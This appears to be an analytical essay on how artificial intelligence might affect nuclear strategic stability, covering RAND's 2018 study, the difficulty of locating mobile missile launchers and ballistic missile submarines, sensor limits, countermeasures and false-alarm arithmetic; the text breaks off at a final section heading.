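# AI and nuclear strategic stability: first-strike fears and ocean transparency

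## Second-strike forces and RAND's 2018 argument

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading a rival from attacking by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if enough of those weapons would survive the rival's best attempt to destroy them. Artificial intelligence might affect that condition by helping an attacker find missiles and submarines that survive by hiding, or by becoming part of the systems through which leaders learn of an attack and order a launch. Geist and Lohn (2018) set out both possibilities in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, written for the RAND Corporation, a non-profit American research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy. Their paper already outlines much of the later dispute.

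### Why striking second matters

A first strike is an attack, nuclear or conventional, meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Strategists use the term counterforce for this kind of targeting, which is aimed at weapons and command systems instead of cities. A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a first strike and still respond with a devastating nuclear strike. When both sides have this capability, starting a nuclear war is suicidal for either.

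Albert Wohlstetter argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterrence depends on "a capability to strike second" rather than on the number of bombs a country has. One outmoded atomic bomb dropped from an obsolete aircraft, he noted, might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. The United States had already faced this problem in 1941, when it stationed B-17 bombers in the Philippines to deter Japan. According to a lecture from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), the aircraft stood lined up for take-off, made an attractive target, and drew the attack they were meant to prevent.

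Survivability is the likelihood that a weapon remains usable after an enemy attack, and states protect their weapons in different ways. A missile silo relies on concrete and steel. Rivals know where it is, but for most of the Cold War their long-range missiles were too inaccurate to destroy it reliably. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 90 per cent by the time they wrote. A mobile launcher, the vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile, survives by moving and hiding. So does a ballistic missile submarine (SSBN), which has tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in. Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, so they have to take off before the warheads arrive.

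Countries use different mixes of nuclear launch systems. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained the choices in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The United States has silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain has only submarines. Russia and China put missiles on large trucks, which American politicians never thought their voters would accept.

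### Three kinds of stability

Strategic stability exists when rivals have no significant incentive to strike first, escalate a crisis or engage in an arms race. Geist and Lohn divide it into three kinds by time scale. First-strike stability holds when no state can launch a surprise attack without significant fear of devastating retaliation. Crisis stability concerns the days when two governments are close to war, neither wants to look weak, and both are moving nuclear forces as signals. Arms-race stability holds when neither side has an exploitable military advantage over the other.

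A measure that strengthens one kind of stability can weaken another. Overwhelming, automatic retaliation is the best protection against a surprise attack, but it is very dangerous in a crisis. Launch under attack, which means firing missiles on warning, before the incoming warheads land, has the same problem to a lesser degree. An attacker must expect to hit empty silos, but the targeted country's leader has only minutes to decide whether the warning is real. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and falsely signalled an American attack.

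Allies complicate matters further. In their short companion piece, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) point out that a nuclear power has to deter its enemies, assure its allies that it would fight for them, and reassure its enemies that it will not attack unprovoked. Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, reckoned that five per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took ninety-five per cent. Washington built a huge arsenal to persuade the Europeans, which led Soviet leaders to suspect that the Americans wanted a first-strike capability.

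### The RAND workshops

RAND held three workshops in 2017 on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica on 1 May. They worked from four scenarios of heightened nuclear rivalry, including one in which Pakistan had used tactical nuclear weapons to repel an Indian invasion, and looked for applications of AI that nuclear states might want. Nineteen people met in San Francisco on 25 May: seven from AI, five from national security, three from both and four from neither. Fifteen met in Arlington, Virginia, on 9 June, including officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department.

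In San Francisco, participants disagreed about whether AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. A subgroup made up mostly of nuclear-security experts concluded that it could. A second subgroup, which included a prominent specialist in generative adversarial networks, was more skeptical. In that technique, one neural network learns to make fakes good enough to fool another. The second subgroup argued that most learning systems are inherently open to such manipulation, so states could use it to keep their launchers hidden.

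Geist and Lohn sort the opinions they heard into three camps. Complacents think the problem too hard: even by 2040, data will be too scarce and decoys too good for a machine to upset the balance. Alarmists think that AI could make existing forces vulnerable, and that an algorithm that barely works would still frighten the other side. Some of them would keep algorithms out of nuclear decisions altogether, even as decision support systems, which inform or advise humans without controlling weapons. Subversionists start from how easily an adversary can fool a learning system, and this can cut either way. A state that trusts itself to fool the enemy's trackers can relax about its missiles, whereas one that trusts itself to fool the enemy's early-warning software may conclude that it could get away with a first strike. (The labels are not neutral. Nobody calls himself complacent.)

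Meetings like these are good for identifying mechanisms and finding where informed people disagree, but they cannot measure how likely those mechanisms are. Geist and Lohn withheld the participants' names under the Chatham House Rule and report only impressions of what people seemed to agree on, without vote counts. They concede that the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in AI safety than is typical of their field, so the Complacents may have been underrepresented. The meetings also opened with scenarios of worsening conflict, which is a reasonable way to find dangers but makes it harder to judge how much weight they deserve.

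The paper also sets aside two possible futures, one in which AI stalls and little changes, and another in which superintelligence saves or destroys humanity and the nuclear balance hardly matters. The rest of the paper considers AI that is very capable but still fallible. Excluding superintelligence now looks too hasty, because the nuclear balance could still matter. For example, Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another.

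### The first-strike argument

Lalwani and Winter-Levy identify three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker can destroy all the defender's weapons in what strategists call a splendid first strike. It can disable nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. It can also intercept any missiles launched in retaliation. Concern about NC3's vulnerability dates back to at least 1959, when RAND's memorandum *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* stated that the control system must survive the attack it is supposed to deter.

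Missile defence is the least promising of these against a large arsenal. The defender has under half an hour to track and hit perhaps hundreds of missiles, decoys usually cost less than interceptors, and an AI system trained to tell decoys from warheads would depend on data that rivals have every reason to falsify. Glenn Kent, who led a Pentagon study of the problem in the 1960s, writes in *Thinking About America's Defense* that he found an attacker could overwhelm any such defence by enlarging its attack, and would spend less than the defender.

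That leaves the weapons themselves. For AI to make a disarming strike against them a serious option, four things have to be true together:

1. AI makes hidden weapons substantially easier to find.
2. The improvement reaches nearly the whole arsenal at once.
3. The defender does not adapt in time.
4. Leaders trust the result enough to act on it.

The first claim, that mobile missiles are becoming easier to find, is the easiest to accept. Lieber and Press make the case in their Belfer Center brief almost without relying on AI. In 1991 the coalition fighting Iraq had enormous difficulty finding mobile missiles. Since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can get their data to commanders faster. AI would help with analysis, because American agencies probably collect more imagery and signals than their analysts can read. But RAND's modelling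 shows that even after a launcher is found, it can drive away while the weapon is in flight.

### Finding all of them

The second premise is much more demanding, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose an attacker has a probability *p* of locating each of *n* hidden weapons at the moment of attack, and that locating one doesn't affect the chance of locating any other. The chance of locating all of them is then *pⁿ*. The figures here are illustrative, not estimates of any real force.

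| Hidden force | Chance of locating each | Chance of locating all | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 submarines | 0.95 | about 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 10 submarines | 0.99 | about 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 100 launchers | 0.99 | about 0.37 | 1 |
| 100 launchers | 0.999 | about 0.90 | 0.1 |

Locating each submarine with 95 per cent probability would be an astonishing feat, but it would still leave a 40 per cent chance that at least one escaped. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure. Against an enemy with both forces in the table, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of locating each weapon would have only about a one in three chance of locating them all. The attacker would then have to hit them more or less simultaneously.

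An attacker who knows where a silo is can improve the chance of destroying it by sending more warheads, which doesn't help in the same way against a submarine that nobody has found. If each warhead has Lieber and Press's 90 per cent chance of destroying its silo, and the outcomes are again assumed to be independent, one warhead for each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact on average. Two for each would leave about two, and with three for each the chance of destroying every silo would exceed 80 per cent.

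The 0.60 figure assumes that the chances of finding each submarine are independent, which simplifies the calculation but is surely false. A decoy that fools the attacker's software in one place will probably fool it everywhere. In the extreme case, the attacker finds either all ten submarines or none. The chance of finding the whole fleet is then 0.95, far higher than 0.60, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the attacker finds none and faces all ten in a war.

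### Adaptation and trust

Defenders have cheap ways to respond, including netting over roads, dummy vehicles and faster launchers. They don't need AI as good as the attacker's to use these, but they do need to notice the problem. Lieber and Press note that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet ballistic missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. Winter-Levy, drawing on work by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, attributes this partly to geography and partly to Soviet slowness in making the boats quieter and changing how they operated. Even then, the United States was nowhere near being able to carry out a splendid first strike, but the episode counts against any confident claim that defenders always keep up.

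AI could make the lag worse because a state can get much better at reading data it already collects without giving its rivals any notice, whereas filling an ocean with sensors would give them years of it. Those rivals may go on trusting hiding places that no longer work.

The side hiding its forces can use AI too, and Geist himself has moved toward this view. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes Geist's 2023 book as arguing that total awareness is out of reach and that AI may power "fog-of-war machines", which deceive with deepfakes, false signals and spoofed radar. A RAND study that Zachary Burdette worked on recommends that the American military look for uses of AI that exploit deception and sheer numbers (Burdette 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*). That advice concerns war in general and does not establish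 that a nuclear power could hide its forces indefinitely.

A leader would also have to trust the AI system before ordering a strike. Lalwani asks us to imagine telling a president that AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. Anyone making that claim would have to be certain that no countermeasure had defeated the system, and nobody can rehearse the strike to check. It is hard to picture a president in peacetime ordering hundreds or thousands of nuclear launches on that basis.

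How successful a first strike would have to be is a political question, and experts disagree about it. Most academic theorists hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve nothing worthwhile, because the rest would devastate the United States. American policy has long leaned towards damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, the relevant column of the table is the last one rather than the one before it, because an attacker willing to miss one launcher in a hundred has a much easier task than one who must destroy them all.

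### When belief is enough

Geist and Lohn's most distinctive claim does not depend on most of these premises. A tracking system, they write, "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. They only sketch the reasoning, but it is easy to fill in. The weaker side has no reason to fear a useless system, and would have nothing left to fire if the system were perfect. In between, it still has weapons but fears it is about to lose them, and the stronger side may see a window of minutes in which an attack could succeed.

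Geist and Lohn's evidence for how a frightened state behaves is mostly Russian. Around 2000, Moscow expected mobile missiles to keep its deterrent safe. It has since gone back to a large silo-based missile with multiple warheads, the Sarmat, a type that is suited to a first strike and is also a tempting target for one. Geist and Lohn infer that Russian leaders lost faith in their mobile launchers and now plan to launch during an attack instead of waiting until it is over. A government in that position can also build more warheads and decoys, scatter its launchers or let lower-ranking officers fire them. All of these steps make retaliation more certain, but most also increase the risk of an accident.

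A state worried about its second-strike forces can also build a new kind of weapon. In November 2015, Russian television briefly showed a briefing slide on Status-6, a nuclear-powered undersea drone with a thermonuclear warhead, designed to cross an ocean and strike the American coast. Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so the drone has to steer itself around defences, and Russian press accounts say it uses AI. Geist and Lohn think Moscow probably conceived it as a last-ditch second-strike weapon, though Western observers saw it as a doomsday machine.

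The weapon, now named Poseidon, has been delayed. Work on its carrier submarine, the *Khabarovsk*, began in July 2014, and the boat was due to enter service in 2020. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that it first put to sea in August 2026. Vladimir Putin claimed in October 2025 that the drone had been tested successfully with its reactor running. A year later, the head of a Russian naval-support movement was still describing the submarine as about to join the fleet (Sputnik, *俄社会组织：“波塞冬”潜航器载具“哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇即将列装海军部队*, 2026).

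Status-6 is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because Geist and Lohn describe it as a response to fear of American counterforce and missile defence in general, with AI as part of the remedy. It does support the broader point that states arm themselves against capabilities their rivals may never have. Exotic hardware has taken Russia more than twelve years. A government that already has early-warning sensors and missiles on alert can respond fastest by adopting launch under attack, which requires only a change of orders, but that response is also the most exposed to a false alarm.

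A government has good reason to worry about even a 10 per cent chance that a rival could disarm it, but the same chance that its own disarming strike would fail is normally enough to stop it from attacking. The sceptics can therefore be right that no sane leader would attempt such a strike, and Geist and Lohn can still be right that the prospect of one makes the world more dangerous. Because the other side can retaliate too, fear alone is not a reason to strike first, and the frightened government must also believe that war is coming anyway.

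In peacetime, an attacker's doubts about whether a first strike would work should easily deter it from attacking a large and varied arsenal, because waiting carries little risk. Once leaders think war is unavoidable, they compare a flawed first strike with being struck first, and destroying most of the enemy's weapons begins to look worthwhile despite those doubts. Small arsenals are more exposed because an attacker has fewer weapons to find. States facing accurate conventional weapons are also more exposed, because an opponent can threaten to use them far more plausibly than nuclear ones.

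RAND's participants agreed that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes a new capability possible, before anyone knows its limits. A 2026 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests this is because people tend to overrate a new technology, then underrate it after it disappoints them, and only later judge it about right. The article also predicts that the less a state trusts its second strike, the more it will be tempted by risky uses of AI in its nuclear forces, and it names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as candidates. There is no real evidence on this yet, but the prediction fits an older argument by the economist Thomas Schelling. He wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that a force that can survive an attack is also the best protection against war by accident or false alarm, because a government that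 expects its weapons to be there tomorrow can wait and check.

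## Finding mobile missile launchers

How safely a government can wait and check depends on how well it can hide its weapons. On land, an attacker has to detect each launcher, identify it, track it, send its location to a weapon, and hit it before it drives away. AI helps a great deal with some of these steps and very little with others.

### From detection to targeting

Detecting a launcher requires a sensor pointing at the right place at the right time, and sensors have become far cheaper. Around 1990, a pair of French SPOT satellites, which cost $200 million each to build, could photograph a given target once a day at a resolution of 10 metres. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare them with the 21 SkySats of the American company Planet, which cost under $5 million each, have half-metre resolution and can photograph the same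 target about six times a day. Planet wants to raise that to 30. Even then, the average gap between photographs would be 48 minutes, in which a launcher travelling at 40 km/h could cover 32 kilometres. Ordinary cameras also do not work at night or through cloud, and algorithms can only find launchers that have been photographed.

Radar works in the dark and through cloud. Synthetic-aperture radar combines the echoes that a satellite collects along its path into a detailed image, and is good for stationary objects. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the slight change in frequency that their motion gives the echo, so it misses a launcher that stops or drives at right angles to the beam.

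AI probably helps most with identification, which means picking a few dozen launchers out of all the lorries in a country. A forum essay, *AI and ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), describes software that continuously scans radar images, sounds and radio emissions and matches anomalies across them, which used to take analysts weeks.

Software can also narrow the search after a launcher disappears from view. Only some roads can take such a heavy vehicle. If it disappears near a junction, a tracking program can project a possible route down each suitable road and discard the routes that later observations rule out. The attacker then has to retarget a missile. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) cites a 1988 American analysis, which found that better procedures could cut the time for retargeting ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. Computers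 have since made retargeting faster, but they can't shorten the missile's flight time.

### Hitting a launcher that can drive away

A launcher moving at speed *v* for time *t* can be anywhere within a circle of area π(*vt*)². At 40 km/h, the circle covers about 140 square kilometres after 10 minutes and about 1,260 after 30. Tripling the time makes the area nine times larger.

Li Bin, an arms-control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, applied this geometry to the DF-31, a Chinese road-mobile missile, in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007). Li assumed that the United States knew where a launcher was and fired 100-kiloton W76 warheads at it from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away, with a flight time of 14 minutes. Each warhead would destroy a launcher within 2.875 kilometres. At China's average road density, the attacker has to cover only the roads, but where roads are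 very dense it has to cover the whole circle the launcher could have reached.

| Launcher's speed | Area it could be in (sq km) | Warheads needed, average roads | Warheads needed, dense roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | about 70 | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | about 270 | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | about 1,390 | 40 | 80 |

RAND's targeting model, which Geist and Lohn describe, gives similar results. At a flight time of ten minutes, covering one launcher takes five W76 warheads or three of the larger, 475-kiloton W88s. Li's formula gives four to eight W76s for the same flight time and a launcher moving at 40 km/h. Nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby need only one or two warheads. With flight times of a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough.

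So the attacker's weapons have to be close, however good its tracking software is. Forward basing is dangerous because a state that sees such weapons gathering around its borders may conclude that it must use its missiles or lose them. An attacker might well choose conventional weapons. Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88* that governments contemplating such strikes in past crises strongly preferred them.

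Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep these weapons a certain distance from the launchers. This is attractive because inspectors can count missile batteries much more easily than they can inspect an algorithm. Such agreements would do less to protect against stealth bombers, which bring their weapons close only when the attack begins.

### The case that launchers are vulnerable

The United States took hunting mobile launchers seriously long before modern AI. The Soviet Union deployed the road-mobile SS-25 in 1985, and that July the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to target such missiles. According to a declassified history of the National Security Agency, the standard was to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force.

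Long and Green write that radio traffic could reveal the launchers' positions. An SS-25 travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply truck with a field kitchen and at least one security vehicle, and their crews might all need to radio one another. Satellites could locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres. Decoding the messages was potentially much better, because once analysts knew which clearing "Location XYZ" was, a crew's routine report would reveal its position. The Americans also wanted a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but they cancelled it when the Cold War ended.

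How well any of this worked is still secret. Censors have removed all of the NSA history's two pages on the agency's contribution. Long and Green infer success partly from American codebreaking in the same period and partly from a Russian officer's account of intercepts that revealed the Soviet Union's rail-mobile missiles. That account was itself based on Western press reports. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the Americans could have hit most of the SS-25s in a war.

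As part of these plans, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE) tried in the late 1980s to use expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists, to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans for B-2 bombers. Geist and Lohn note that the AI of the time struggled with such work. Machine vision is much better today, so the failure of software from SAPE's era is weak evidence of what is possible now.

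Sceptics usually point to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green think this is a poor analogy. Nobody had mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand. Their crews used landlines and couriers instead of radio, and a Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25. Pilots also took few risks because the missiles didn't threaten the American homeland. The pilots were dropping conventional bombs, which have to land much closer to the target than nuclear warheads do.

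Since then the United States has acquired the RQ-170 stealth drone, ground sensors small enough to disguise as rocks, and a system that combines intercepts from the ground, air and space to locate phone calls in real time. Long and Green argue that these tools could build a detailed picture of where launchers go. They take no position on whether an American first strike would ever have succeeded.

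Lieber and Press make the broader case in "The New Era of Counterforce", the article behind their Belfer Center brief. They mapped how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could watch and concluded that its launchers were very exposed. As Ludvik notes, they concede in a footnote that the result can't be applied directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China. (That is rather a lot to leave to a footnote.)

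Even North Korea has over 200 launchers for shorter-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, according to 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026). At RAND's rate of five W76 warheads per launcher, covering them all would take more than a thousand. An attacker would have to rely on weapons based nearby, or guess which launchers had the nuclear missiles.

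AI matters most in the version of the argument in Bracken's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020). Bracken describes "high touch" reconnaissance, which would observe a launcher repeatedly through drone video, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and human informants. AI would direct the search and pick out the targets. He expects no breakthrough from any single sensor, but he does expect rapid progress because most of the underlying technology comes from commercial companies.

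He also points out that no country has ever sent all its mobile missiles into the field. This may be the defender's biggest weakness. A launcher in its garrison is a fixed target, but a government that disperses its whole force in a crisis appears to be preparing for war and might provoke the attack it fears.

### The case that launchers can still hide

Li's analysis supports both sides. He assumed that China would have about 20 DF-31s. If the United States had located them all, driving around would not have saved them. Even at 80 warheads per missile, the attack would have needed 1,600 warheads, and American submarines then carried 1,632 W76s. The missiles' survival therefore depended on staying hidden.

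Li tested whether mobile missile launchers could hide from a proposed American system of 21 radar satellites. On a street with three-storey buildings, the chance of detection was less than one in four, because a satellite low in the sky couldn't see the launcher and one almost overhead would have it in a blind spot. Trees on both sides of the road cut the chance to almost nothing. A launcher that turned at a busy junction could disappear from the radar for a moment and reappear as one of several moving dots.

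China could also put a flat-sided cover over the truck to deflect the radar beam. In theory this would shrink the launcher's radar cross-section, which measures how strong an echo it returns, from 10 square metres to 0.01. The United States would then need 2,139 satellites instead of 21. Even a cover that reduced the cross-section only to 0.2 square metres would raise the number to 200. Li advised China to move a few launchers occasionally in peacetime, in cloudy weather and without their warheads, to avoid the danger of a sudden mass dispersal.

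Long and Green object that Li considers only radar satellites and leaves out drones, radio intercepts and ground sensors. The criticism is fair, but those alternatives are hard to use across a country as large and well defended as China. An unsigned proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) argues that radar satellites are the only way to watch wide areas at night and through cloud. The satellites' orbits are predictable, and if coverage lapses for tens of minutes, a crew can drive a launcher tens of kilometres and hide it again. The attacker then loses track of the launcher for as long as it stays hidden.

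In *Hide and Seek*, his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated satellite constellations and attacks on the launchers of a large and a lesser nuclear power. He found that tracking would take 50 or more radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat it. In a 2023 seminar, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, he extended the argument to several kinds of sensor working together. He argued that simple changes in how crews operate are enough to keep launchers survivable today.

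MacDonald's price may already be out of date. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of reaching low orbit at about $65,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites cost about $250,000 each, and more than 5,800 were working by April 2024, so Li's figure of 2,139 satellites no longer seems implausible.

A radar satellite is harder to make cheaply, though, because it must transmit enough power to get an echo back. For a given search, the required power multiplied by the antenna's area rises with the fourth power of the range. Halving the range cuts this requirement sixteenfold, but each satellite then covers only about a quarter as much ground. The tradeoff still favours large numbers of small satellites in low orbits, which the industry is moving towards. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted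 research could cut the cost much further.

Cheaper satellites would weaken one part of MacDonald's case, since a large enough constellation would close the gaps in coverage during which launchers move. They would help much less against jammers and decoys. His conclusion that tracking is unaffordable therefore looks weaker than his conclusion that it is easy to defeat.

### Countermeasures and the attacker's replies

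A decoy that has to fool only one sensor can be very cheap. Fooling several is harder, because a convincing fake has to give off heat, shake the ground like a heavy truck and travel with a convoy that uses its radios. AI that compares data from different sensors will expose many crude decoys. The defender can also make the real launchers cold, quiet and hard to tell from the fakes, but a crew that goes out of contact to maintain radio silence is slow to receive an order to fire.

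Li reports that Chinese units already use camouflage nets that distort infrared signals. A net hides a parked launcher, but an attacker who has watched every road out can infer that it is still there. Jammers can blind radar satellites, but because jamming suggests that something nearby may be worth hiding, the defender also has to jam many empty valleys.

A country could take the more drastic step of destroying the satellites that track its launchers. China showed it could do this in 2007 by shooting down one of its own ageing weather satellites, as Gallagher and Sankaran note in *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities*. Participants in one RAND workshop preferred attacking the sensors and communications to attacking the AI itself. But the attacker hunting the launchers can spread the tracking over hundreds of small satellites so that losing a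 few matters less, and shooting at them during a crisis could look like the start of a first strike.

The defender can also try to deceive the image classifier, the software that decides whether an object is a launcher. Geist and Lohn cite experiments in which changes too small for a person to notice made a classifier put an image in whatever category the experimenter chose. Such attacks can work without access to the trained system. A missile crew has a harder task because it can change only the truck and its surroundings, not the image itself, and its disguise has to work from many angles, in changing light and on radar. The attacker can respond by training its software on known tricks, running several different classifiers and having people check the results.

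Corrupting the training data looks more promising. Geist and Lohn point out that an adversary can do this by setting a false precedent with its behavior. A missile force that used the same forest clearings for ten years would train its enemy's software to look there, and could go somewhere else in a war. The attacker might not discover the deception until the missiles were in the air.

### Launcher hunting in recent wars

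In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's mobile launchers and missile stores. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports Israel's claim to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves but only tens in the next ones. This was a far better result than the Scud hunt, but even by Israel's count two-thirds of the launchers survived. Cutting the enemy's rate of fire also helps much more in a conventional war than against a nuclear power.

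CSIS attributes the success of Israel's campaign in Iran to years of intelligence work, infiltration of the Iranian military, precision weapons, and drones that Israel had smuggled into the country. AI plays no part in its account, so the campaign is weak evidence about what AI adds. It is better evidence about forward basing, the placement of weapons near their targets. Ukraine used a similar method that month against Russian bombers, launching small drones from cargo trucks after 18 months of preparation. Smuggled drones avoid long flight times, and an agreement about where armies may station missiles would not cover them.

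The same CSIS analysis applies a 2020 model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to an American nuclear attack on China. Few of China's long-range mobile missiles would survive if the attack caught them in peacetime. If they were on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. These results depend heavily on the assumed chances of detection. CSIS considers such an attack very difficult because the United States would have to keep many warheads in reserve against Russia and could not count on controlling the air over China long enough to hunt launchers with aircraft.

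The United States now has to hide launchers of its own. Its Army and Marine Corps are forming mobile missile units for a possible war in the Pacific. In *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, Wermeling (2026) writes that these units' ability to survive against China is in question.

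## Finding ballistic missile submarines

Seawater stops radar and most radio waves almost at once, so a radar satellite that can pick out a lorry on a mountain road is almost useless against a submerged submarine. Even the clearest water scatters and absorbs laser light within a few hundred metres. Low-frequency sound travels much further, so navies find submarines mainly by listening for them.

### What sensors can detect

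Passive sonar means listening for the sound a vessel makes, without sending out a signal. A nuclear submarine's propeller and the machinery that turns its reactor's heat into motion both make noise. Hydrophones, or underwater microphones, on the seabed or on a long cable towed behind a ship pick up this noise. One array of hydrophones usually gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so a hunter has to manoeuvre and take several bearings to locate the target.

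Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites a Chinese navy study of how far American sensors could hear submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide exit from the East China Sea. A large seabed array could hear a slow submarine at between 5 and 63 kilometres, and a fast one at 50 to 90. An array towed behind a ship could hear a slow submarine at only 1 to 6 kilometres.

These ranges vary so much because ocean conditions vary. In the deep South China Sea, background noise can change a hundredfold between winter and summer. Off Hainan Island, a small change in direction can alter the strength of the arriving sound by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Temperature also affects how sound travels, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that ocean warming will shorten detection ranges in most of the areas it studied in the North Atlantic and Western Pacific. Submarines are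 already so quiet that two carrying nuclear missiles, one British and one French, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

Active sonar sends a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it works even against a silent submarine. But the target can hear the pulse from much further away than the hunter can hear the echo. A navy can avoid this problem by putting the transmitter in one place and silent receivers in others. European Security & Defence (2025) suggests that long-endurance underwater drones are changing the old preference for silence, presumably because a navy would much rather reveal the position of a drone than a crewed submarine.

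Other sensors have much shorter ranges or work only in favourable conditions. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft can detect this from about a kilometre away. Some claim quantum sensors could extend the range to six kilometres. Because the distortion weakens with the cube of distance, this would require a sensor 216 times as sensitive, which would also respond to many more decoys.

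Lidar and radar are the two candidates for detecting submarines from space. Lidar fires laser pulses and times the reflections, and can either image a submarine directly or detect its disturbance of the surface, according to a CSIS primer. Stefanick calculates that a satellite in low orbit, moving at about 7 kilometres a second, would need some 2,000 pulses a second to hit a ten-metre-wide hull three times. At one joule a pulse, that would require a two-kilowatt laser, which still couldn't penetrate the cloud that covers the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the time.

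Radar penetrates cloud but not water, so it searches for a moving submarine's wake, which sometimes reaches the surface. In Chinese simulations, the chance of detection fell sharply when the wind was strong or the submarine was slow or deep, and missile submarines on patrol are normally both.

### Searching for something that moves

Suppose a hunter can sweep an entire patrol area once in time *T*. If the submarine lay still, one sweep would find it. A moving submarine can wander into water that the hunter has already searched, so the chance of finding it within time *t* is roughly:

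P(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*/*T*)

One full sweep, which takes time *T*, has a 63 per cent chance of finding the submarine. The chance rises to 95 per cent after about 3*T* and 99 per cent after about 4.6*T*, but it never reaches 100 per cent.

Stefanick applies this to five Russian or five Chinese missile submarines, each in its own patrol area of 600,000 square kilometres. The United States knows the boundaries of these areas and sends two attack submarines, which hunt other vessels, into each. The attack submarines move at 10 km/h and detect everything within 10 kilometres. They need 63 days to sweep an area fully and about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the missile submarine in it. The chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after about 180.

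These assumptions favor the hunters, who never get a false alarm and whom nobody tries to stop. Under these assumptions, if AI doubled the range at which the hunters could hear their targets, which would be an enormous advance in sonar, *T* would halve, but the search would still take about three months.

### False alarms

Searching for submarines by sound in a noisy ocean means deciding, thousands or millions of times an hour, whether a faint sound is a submarine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten submarines are hiding in an area divided into 100,000 cells. The software detects 99 per cent of the submarines but also reports one in 0.1 per cent of the empty cells, which produces about 10 real detections and 100 false alarms. If AI cut the false alarms tenfold without missing any more submarines, about half of the reports would be real, up from about one in eleven.

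| Result of one look at the whole area | Original software | After a tenfold cut in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True contacts | about 10 | about 10 |
| False contacts | about 100 | about 10 |
| Chance that a given contact is real | about 9% | about 50% |
| Chance of missing at least one submarine | about 10% | about 10% |

This large improvement would save the hunters many wasted journeys. But they still wouldn't know which half of their contacts were real, and they would be just as likely as before to miss a submarine. They would also need sensors that could cover all 100,000 cells. Any detector can produce fewer false alarms by ignoring faint sounds, so the AI has to do so while still detecting quiet submarines.

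Even with the original software, a quick second look would remove most false contacts caused by random noise, but not those caused by wrecks or decoys, which would still be there.

The time saved by reducing false alarms depends on how much time hunters were spending on them. If a hunter meets a false alarm every two hours of searching and spends an hour investigating each, the search takes about 50 per cent longer. Cutting false alarms tenfold reduces that delay to about 5 per cent. If false alarms were already rare, the cut makes almost no difference.

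### From one detection to a whole fleet

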